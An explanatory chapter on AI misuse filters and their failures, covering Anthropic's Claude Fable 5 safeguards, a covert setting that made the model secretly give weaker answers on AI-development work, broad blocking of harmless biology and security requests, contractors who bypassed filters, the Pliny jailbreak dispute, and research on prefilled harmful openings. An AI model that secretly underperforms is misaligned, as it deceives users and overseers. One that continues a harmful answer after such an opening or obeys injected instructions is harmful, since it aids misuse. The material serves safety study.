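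This is encouraging for anyone who relies on probes, because the filter can improve along with the model it monitors. Before training anything, a safety team can also decide whether more labels are worth buying. But the study used base models, not finished chat models, and its measure averages performance over every threshold. A filter allowed to refuse only one exchange in 2,000 has to work at one extreme threshold, where a probe with a good average could still do badly.

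### HaloGuard, an open version

Anthropic has not released the weights of its classifiers, so other companies cannot install them. Astroware AI, a small American company, published an open alternative in July 2026. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two input classifiers, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, built from Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models. An organisation that runs a downloaded model such as DeepSeek's R1 could use one to screen prompts before they reach the model.

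The developers applied Anthropic's method to many subjects besides weapons. Their constitution has 46 policies, 29 on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, and they divided these policies into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, they generated harmless counterparts on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different purpose, such as teaching, journalism or defence. They also wrote harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages so that the classifier would not learn to treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of danger.

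Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard blocked 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. It beat other open filters with up to 27 billion parameters on a combined measure of accuracy. The larger version blocked only 3.5% of harmless prompts. The developers reviewed the remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were labeling mistakes in the benchmarks, which may be right, though they were evaluating their own product.

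HaloGuard's 4.3% cannot be compared with the 0.05% for Anthropic's system, because benchmarks contain far more borderline prompts than ordinary traffic. More importantly, HaloGuard reads only the user's prompt. Anthropic abandoned separate input checks partly because attackers could hide a request from them, and HaloGuard's developers plan to add checks on answers later. HaloGuard's open weights also let attackers practise against the filter in private, though they let independent researchers look for its faults in the same way.

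### Eleven months without the filter

In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block harmful biology content. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this in a Risk Report published on 14 August 2026.

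A software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use switched off the blocking on these platforms. The model and the classifier were not at fault. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that the same flag also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have caught. If only the blocking had been switched off, reviewers could have noticed a growing list of alarms. Without that record, they had no sign of the failure unless they went back to the conversations.

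Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors had no screening that could reliably stop a person seeking a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer with one of its vendors. The job would have been good cover, since red-teamers are supposed to ask for prohibited material.

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking by biology classifiers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks. The timing suggests that the investigation may also have exposed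 the eleven-month gap, although neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the two discoveries.

### The search for misuse

Anthropic then looked for misuse in the transcripts it had kept. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message a person sent during the gap for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, which left 62.

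Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations about knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It believes a person would need sustained help over weeks to make real progress towards a biological weapon.

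That conclusion is plausible, but the review is weaker than its size suggests because staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts. Any transcripts from a malicious person working as a red-teamer would have been among the 378. If ten of the 378 had contained real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time.

Sonnet 5 also searched only the human side of the conversations. Anthropic researchers had shown in January that some attacks are hard to recognise without reading the question and the answer together. Most contractors had no reason to disguise their requests, because nothing was blocking them, but they may not have known this.

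The length of the conversations is only partly reassuring. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 per person over eleven months, so somebody could have spread a long project over many short conversations. To catch such patterns elsewhere, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some customers had chosen Anthropic's service on the condition that it kept no data, and heavily regulated ones are likely to object, according to ai.rud.is.

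### The corrected risk estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the filters were still off, rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low. In August the company changed the February rating to low. It explained that it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, and that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

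In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) pointed to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of old records. Mowshowitz used the case to question the company's confidence that its monitoring would reveal a seriously misaligned model. The same doubt applies to filters that fail without anyone noticing.

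Anthropic also deliberately exempts some AI agents from its classifiers. An outsider might hijack one with instructions hidden in a web page and use it for work on a weapon, but Anthropic considers this extremely unlikely. It reasons that anyone who could reliably hijack exempt agents would already be doing so to get free computing for ordinary tasks, and that no large operation of this kind is known. The lack of known operations is fair evidence that such hijacking is hard, but weaker evidence against a single attack by someone who wants to avoid notice.

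These gaps matter more as the models improve. Anthropic now says that its models may give significant help to people seeking novel weapons. Its earlier rules required stricter treatment for a model that could "significantly help" them, but the company has since changed the threshold to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic judges that its models do not meet the new standard. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario to plan for, but worries about considering only that one.

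Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can request an outside review of the Risk Reports but did not request one for the August report. Mowshowitz wants the Trust to at least request one next time. An outside reviewer could start with the other 348 red-teaming transcripts.

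## Claude Fable 5, a model released behind filters

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of organisations that defend important software, under Project Glasswing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company considered models of this class too dangerous for general release because they were so good at finding software flaws. On 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public and relied on filters to block access to its dangerous abilities.

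Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) confirms that the successor's two names refer to the same underlying model. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing's partners. Fable 5, which anyone could use, had extra classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

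Anthropic was worried about the model's abilities in biology as well as hacking. In the system card for both versions, Anthropic (2026) wrote that an unfiltered Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It also conceded that a sophisticated and determined state might have a significant chance of gaining those abilities anyway, for example by stealing the weights, which could then be run without the classifiers on Anthropic's servers.

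Anthropic made the filters broad on purpose. It later explained that it had blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions across all users, but a minority of users could still be blocked almost entirely. For example, if 3% of sessions concern biology and nearly all of them fall back, biologists can hardly use Fable for their work, yet the overall rate can stay below 5%.

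### What a fallback does

In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice naming the model that answered. Programmers who use the API get a refusal with a category code unless they choose automatic fallback. In some other Anthropic interfaces, the fallback is automatic and users cannot turn it off.

Most people would rather have an answer from Opus 4.8 than a refusal. Fallback also gives Anthropic a simple safety argument. If Opus 4.8 handles every request about hacking, Fable gives attackers no help that they couldn't already get from Opus 4.8. The argument covers only the requests that the classifier flags, so it depends on the classifier catching requests about hacking.

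The weaker model also has weaker defences against prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog, noticed this in Anthropic's tests of a later version, Fable 5.1. In web browsing, 21 of the 29 successful attacks hit a fallback model. A false alarm from the cybersecurity filter can therefore leave a harmless user with a model that is easier to hijack.

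### Six months of corrections

Anthropic began changing Fable's safeguards within two days of the launch.

| Date in 2026 | Problem | Who raised it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–11 June | Fable secretly gave weaker answers about AI development | Researchers and developers | A visible fallback |
| Days after launch | A claimed jailbreak | A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator | None, as Anthropic disputed the claim |
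| 12 June – 1 July | A way to make Fable find software flaws | Amazon researchers, then the US government | Suspension, then a new classifier |
| 7 August | Blocks on harmless biology questions | Users, as Anthropic had expected | New rules and a retrained classifier |
| 1 September | Blocks on harmless coding and security work | Developers and security workers | Fable 5.1, with updated filters |
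| 30 November (announced) | Classifiers too weak for newer models | Anthropic | A pause in general releases |

### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also had a safeguard against helping rivals build advanced AI models. It covered work such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train very large models. In the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less effectively than it could.

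Anthropic took this measure because it did not want to speed up developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers found the passage in a 319-page document within hours. Nathan Lambert, the author of the book on RLHF, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would continue to use its best model for its own frontier research, so the frontier would still advance and the policy would only increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Goldman collected these reactions the day after the launch.

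Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, because an attacker who receives a clear refusal knows to try again with different wording. But hiding it also conceals the filter's mistakes. A researcher wrongly flagged by the classifier would conclude that Fable was bad at the task, and would have no reason to report a false positive. Outsiders who tested Fable's skill at AI research could not have trusted their results.

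Anthropic reversed the policy almost immediately. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman on 10 June, and by 11 June Anthropic had rewritten the system card to describe a visible fallback to Opus. The company kept the classifier and changed only what happened after a flag. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the whole category of refusals would be much better. Lambert was milder about the openly announced filters, accepting in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic was within its rights to use them, although they seemed quite sensitive.

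### The disputed jailbreak

In the same week, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was its system prompt.

Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the answers had not come from Fable and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which Anthropic described as a known weakness of nearly all large language models. The classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming its refusals does not disable them.

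If Anthropic's description of the answers is right, Pliny got past the safety training but did not test the classifiers on anything seriously dangerous. The reply also shows that Anthropic expected little of the training alone. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a reward programme without finding a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak.

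### Withdrawn on the government's order

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred access by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

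The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government and concluded that the finding was minor. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic believed the technique had exposed routine defensive work that the filters blocked only as a precaution.

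The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also identifies this technique as the one that prompted the controls. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (notice reposted by Willison, 2026), and Fable 5 came back the next day after 19 days offline.

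By Anthropic's account, the patch added little security. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws unless its own safeguards stop it. The patch also caused more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. But the government had to act before anyone had finished those comparisons, and a technique that works on easy flaws might have worked on harder ones too. Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in describing the bypass as minor. Anthropic also reported that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

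As part of the return, Anthropic promised the government that it would give designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds in response.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers' threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls these extra blocked requests the safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

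The margin helps against jailbreaks because rewording a harmful request may lower its score without making it look entirely safe. Suppose a harmful request would normally score 0.9, and rewording brings it down to 0.5. A filter with a threshold of 0.6 lets the request through, but one with a threshold of 0.3 still blocks it. The lower threshold also blocks a harmless debugging question that scores 0.35. These numbers are invented, but every choice of margin involves a tradeoff between missing jailbreaks and blocking harmless requests.

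After Fable returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers were supposed to block. Many of the items are "dual use", meaning that both attackers and defenders need them.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, testing industrial control systems | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
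| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, log analysis, responding to an attack, education | Allow, although the margin catches some |

The high-risk category is the hardest to filter, because the same request may come from an attacker or from someone the system's owner has hired to test its security. A classifier can't reliably tell from the text who is asking or whether the owner has agreed. Blocking everyone is safe but deprives defenders of the strongest tool, and attackers may find another one.

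Anthropic considers a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only material in the margin, because that material is probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific danger, is more serious, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious. Anthropic rated all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Amazon's report showed that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

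Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** on how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

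They add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise if the total understates the danger but may not lower. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Every security scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The rating would be the same even if the jailbreak took a single prompt and anyone could find it online.

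The same behaviour would have been far more serious in December 2021, because Anthropic's example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then. Capability gain would be high, but breadth would be 0 if the technique worked only on this flaw, so the total might look modest. Reviewers could then raise the level, since Anthropic gives a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

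Measuring against existing tools makes sense, because blocking something that attackers can already do protects nobody. But it makes each company's score depend on other companies' safeguards. If three rival models can all be jailbroken to provide the same dangerous ability, each company can cite the other two and score its own jailbreak at zero. The discoverability score is also unstable, because a technique known only to a trusted tester scores 0 until somebody posts it online.

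The scale would also have favoured Anthropic in June. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain was zero and the finding would have been rated CJS-0. This is a good reason for people outside the company to set the scores in a dispute, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. Anthropic has invited criticism of the draft and opened a programme for researchers to report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, which had run Anthropic's earlier classifier tests.

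### Complaints from coders and security workers

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, tried Fable 5 soon after its launch. He told CSO that the system had sent his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. This was one person's early testing, but the blocks were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, because its later list classifies incident response and log analysis as benign.

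Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune that the filters would block some harmless requests at first. She said the company was working on improvements but had wanted to release the model as soon as it safely could.

When Fable returned in July with its stricter classifier, many developers thought that Anthropic had made the model worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking group took a day to find that the weights were unchanged but the filter was sending some of the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's notices are easy to miss in a long automated job because nobody is watching the screen. The hidden safeguard caused a similar problem, although here the information was available to anyone who looked.

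Fable 5.1 made it easier to measure how much the filters lowered performance, because Anthropic published its results beside those of Mythos 5.1, which has identical weights. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Paddo noted that Anthropic attributed the gap to cybersecurity filters, which had triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

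### A wider margin and fewer false alarms

Fable 5.1 appeared on 1 September. Its unfiltered version, Mythos 5.1, was better at hacking than any model Anthropic had released before. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox browser, with some of the browser's usual defences missing. Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Claude Opus 5. The attempts started from known crashes, so they show skill at exploiting flaws more than at finding them.

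Because of this skill, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1. It also reported that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* puts the reduction in cybersecurity false positives at 60%. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

A wider margin should normally mean more false alarms, but a better classifier can offset the increase. If the classifier gives harmless requests much lower scores than before, a company can lower its threshold and still block fewer of them. Or Anthropic may have meant that the margin was wider than Opus 5's, not Fable 5's, since its explanation directly follows a comparison with Opus 5.

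The rules also changed with Fable 5.1, which lets all users search source code, the text that programmers write, for security flaws. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, the versions that computers run, because attackers often can't get the source code. This rule makes sense for a company's private software, but it protects open-source programs less, since anyone can read their code.

Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak in Fable 5.1, though this doesn't rule out one rated high on the company's scale. In an automated test where an attacking model could make 400 calls and rewind after each failure, attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. The new filters were apparently less annoying than the old ones and about as hard to beat.

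### Biology after the August rewrite

Anthropic had begun with a nearly complete block on biology, so it had more room to improve there. On 7 August, it replaced the classifier with one trained on rewritten rules, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

Users could now ask Fable to explain laboratory results, symptoms or school biology with far fewer interruptions, and healthcare workers could get more help with clinical tasks. The filter still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecule design, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Blocked requests now went to Opus 5, which was newer than the model that had received them at launch.

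The 85% figure reflects two changes. The new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, but Anthropic also described more kinds of harmless use in the rules, which changed what the classifier was meant to flag. The company checked that the new version would "generally" still trigger on harmful and dual-use research. It didn't say how often the old or new version missed such content, so outsiders can't tell whether the new one misses more.

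Professional biologists gained much less. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, had complained at the launch that researchers using AI against cancer or Alzheimer's disease would find Fable unhelpful. He argued that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows scientific progress. In August, Anthropic admitted that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

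Anthropic defended the filters by arguing that dangerous and useful biology often look alike. Researchers who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from the study of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can describe a dangerous project in the same terms. Anthropic accepted many wrongful blocks because it thought a single successful misuse could be catastrophic.

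That position is reasonable for a classifier that knows nothing about the user, but less convincing as a permanent rule, because it keeps the model from the people who could do the most good with it.

### Trusted access

Anthropic responds to both biologists and security workers by checking who they are. Verified users get a version with fewer filters, so the company no longer has to guess a person's purpose from one request. Access to Mythos 5 began this way, with Glasswing's partners. By September, Anthropic had a Life Sciences Verification Program that relaxed the biology safeguards on Mythos 5.1 for vetted people and organisations, and it planned to add the model to a similar cybersecurity programme.

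Enterprise customers could also use Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. Mythos 5.1 runs inside it, so these customers benefit from the stronger model without being able to prompt it freely.

Anthropic had recently expanded both verification programmes when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity could apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

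Trusted access leaves the difficult judgement of a user's purpose to the people who review applications instead of a classifier. They can consider an applicant's employer and record, which are much better evidence of this than the wording of a prompt. But someone can steal a verified account, and an employee of a respectable laboratory can misuse one. Anthropic has reason to take this risk seriously, because its own contractors had worked without its biology filters for eleven months, many of them after weak vetting. Established institutions can also prove their good intentions more easily than students or independent researchers.

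Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that customers also objected to the 30-day data retention Anthropic had required for models of this class since June. Anthropic responded in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. It was due to reach enterprise customers later that year.

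### The pause in November

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on slowing the development of AI, in which he disclosed that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models, delaying some launches. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Anthropic had judged its misuse classifiers too weak for more capable models and wanted to improve them first.

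Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Headlines tended to merge this delay with the release pause, but the delay concerns a model that does not exist yet, while the pause holds back models because of the filters they would be released with. Anthropic had separately limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

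Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that no incident prompted the training delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the delays to releases and internal use costly. Investors did not seem alarmed, as the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

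The release pause is the clearest case so far of a company treating the quality of its filters as a condition of release. Outsiders cannot check how strict the condition is, because Amodei's statement includes no test score or threshold. The statement also leaves unclear whether the classifiers missed too many attacks or could catch them only by blocking too many harmless users. When Anthropic faced the second problem in June, it launched anyway and sent almost every biology question to an older model.

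## Experiments on how far a fix carries over

After Amazon's report in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. An attacker who is blocked will try a variation or a different technique, so the value of a patch depends on how many untried attacks it also stops. Researchers can estimate this by training a defence on some attacks and testing it on others.

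### A thousand variations on one jailbreak

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. They proposed that companies watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly train a filter to block the whole family of related jailbreaks.

To test the idea, the researchers gave the defender between one and 25 successful examples of each of six known jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations for each strategy, keeping the method but changing the harmful request. The researchers used these and an equal number of harmless prompts to retrain an input classifier that screened requests to three chat models, including GPT-4o.

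The retrained classifier was then tested on two sets of new attacks. One used the same strategies with new harmful requests. The other altered each strategy in a way not seen in training, such as by adding an extra layer of disguise. After training on a single example of each strategy, the classifier cut the success rate of the unaltered strategies by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered ones by a factor of more than 15. Of every 1,000 attacks that used to work, about four of the unaltered kind would still get through, compared with about 64 of the altered kind.

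The gap probably arises because the imitations copy the style and structure of the original example. The classifier trains on a thousand examples of one pattern and none of the altered version, so it stops an altered attack only to the extent that the attack resembles the original. Results from a cruder defence in the same experiment support this explanation. That defence, which searched prompts for matching strings of text, also cut familiar attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on altered attacks than the classifier did, because a small change of wording can prevent a match.

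When the team retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks across both sets succeeded. Adding imitations of those examples, generated in 1,000 attempts per strategy, reduced the rate to about 1.3%.

Even the altered attacks belonged to the six strategies in the training set, so the 15-fold reduction doesn't apply to a new strategy. The attackers also couldn't study the retrained classifier and adapt to it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the defence works may find ways to exploit it.

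The fix seemed to have little effect on harmless users. Refusals rose only slightly on a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, but the harmless training prompts came from the same collection, which probably made the increase smaller. Anthropic's patch for Fable 5 caused noticeably more false alarms in ordinary coding.

Rapid response also depends on somebody noticing the jailbreak. The experiment assumed that the company could recognise harmful answers after sending them, but Anthropic went eleven months without a record of what its classifiers would have caught on its contractor platforms. A fix can't undo the harm from a single answer, so the method suits dangers that require a long series of answers, as Anthropic says making a biological weapon does.

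### Unfamiliar attackers in 2026

Companies now routinely use much of this approach. OpenAI widened GPT-5.6's filters to cover the jailbreaks its automated search found, and it tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds. The UK AI Security Institute still kept finding new jailbreaks. The 2024 experiment would lead us to expect this, because training a filter on known families of jailbreaks doesn't particularly help it block a new family.

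To test whether the effects of training the model itself carry over, OpenAI took half of GPT-6 Astra's test prompts from an unfamiliar attacker. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the 91.5% comes from that evenly divided set, Astra must have refused at least 83% of the unfamiliar attacker's requests, even if it refused every one from the familiar attacker, which would be substantial carry-over. The comparison with Sol is less informative, because OpenAI designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

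In a harder test, an attacker responds to the model's answers over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Even a model that resists 99% of attempts would probably fail at least once in 100 independent attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on earlier models in this test too, against attackers quite different from those used in its training.

### Safety training in the first few words

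Safety training can also fail to carry over from the beginning of an answer to the rest of it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined how the base and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, differ. They used a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo to write harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. They then gave these answers to both versions of each model one token at a time and compared the probabilities each version assigned to the next token.

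Their measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, adds up the differences over all possible next tokens:

divergence = sum of p(trained) × ln(p(trained) / p(base))

The divergence is zero if both versions assign the same probabilities. Suppose the base model begins a harmful answer 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, while the trained model begins it 1% of the time and refuses 99% of the time. The divergence is then about 1.54. If the probabilities later in the answer are 78% and 22% for the trained model and still 80% and 20% for the base model, the divergence is only about 0.001.

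In both models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have.

A second experiment used the base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety training. They gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the instructions, respectively. When the researchers made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

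Safety training needs to change only the opening of a response to produce a refusal, because a base model has already learned that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. RLHF favors this small change because it penalizes moving away from the starting model. Ordinary training examples don't correct the shortcut. People who write example answers don't start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse halfway through, and a model that always opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a bad start for a reward model to penalize.

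The weakness is easiest to see if we split the probability of a harmful answer in two:

chance of harmful answer = chance of harmful opening × chance of continuing after that opening

Suppose training cuts the chance that a model starts a harmful answer to 0.1%, but leaves a 90% chance that it continues once it has started. The model then gives harmful answers only 0.09% of the time, which looks excellent in an ordinary test. But if an attack produces the harmful opening, the chance of a harmful answer rises to 90%. In the safety-trained version of Llama-2, a harmful opening of five tokens led to a harmful answer 42.1% of the time.

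### Teaching a model to recover from a bad start

Qi and colleagues tried to reduce the second probability by training Llama-2 on 256 safety examples. In about half the training cases, the text began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, then switched abruptly to a refusal. The other half began with the refusal. The researchers also mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The recovery training did not include the last two kinds of attack, each of which the researchers tested on their main set of harmful requests and on another set from earlier research.

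| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Automatically optimised prompts, main set | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Automatically optimised prompts, other set | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Changed sampling settings, main set | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Changed sampling settings, other set | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The fix also worked against attacks outside its training, but unevenly. It cut successful attacks by more than 90% when they began with a harmful opening, but only by about half when they used optimised prompts on the main set. The fix reduced general ability slightly, with Llama-2's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5% in a standard comparison.

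A fix also has to survive later training, which can easily weaken shallow safety by accident. When the researchers fine-tuned the ordinary Llama-2 chat model to summarise dialogues, its rate of harmful answers to the test instructions rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although the summaries were not meant to weaken its safety. Gemma's rate barely changed. A training rule that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens kept Llama-2's rate to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

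The same rule protected both models well against deliberately harmful fine-tuning, but only a company that controls the training can impose it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. The model with recovery training also remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

Later work suggests that the shallow pattern persists under standard methods but is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a method that presents training examples in stages with direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that learns from ranked answers without a separate reward model. It measured how strongly each method suppressed the successive tokens of unsafe answers. Across three models, average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens was 3.3 with direct preference optimisation and 9.0 with the staged method. The staged models also resisted harmful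 openings better.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity can contain a clear signal that an answer is harmful even as the model continues writing it. The signal was weak at the words of the answer itself, but much clearer when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and clearer still as the answer grew longer. A system can use this signal to stop an answer at any point, much as a probe does. So safety training is "shallow" in how it changes what these models write, but the models may hold enough information to do better.

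It's harder to say how far the 2024 finding applies to the leading models of 2026. The measurement requires the token probabilities of both the base model and the finished one, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally release. Many of their models also reason at length before answering, so the first words a user reads are no longer the first the model produces. This lets the model consider the request before it starts its answer, but the reasoning could go wrong too.

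### Rewarding the most useful safe answer

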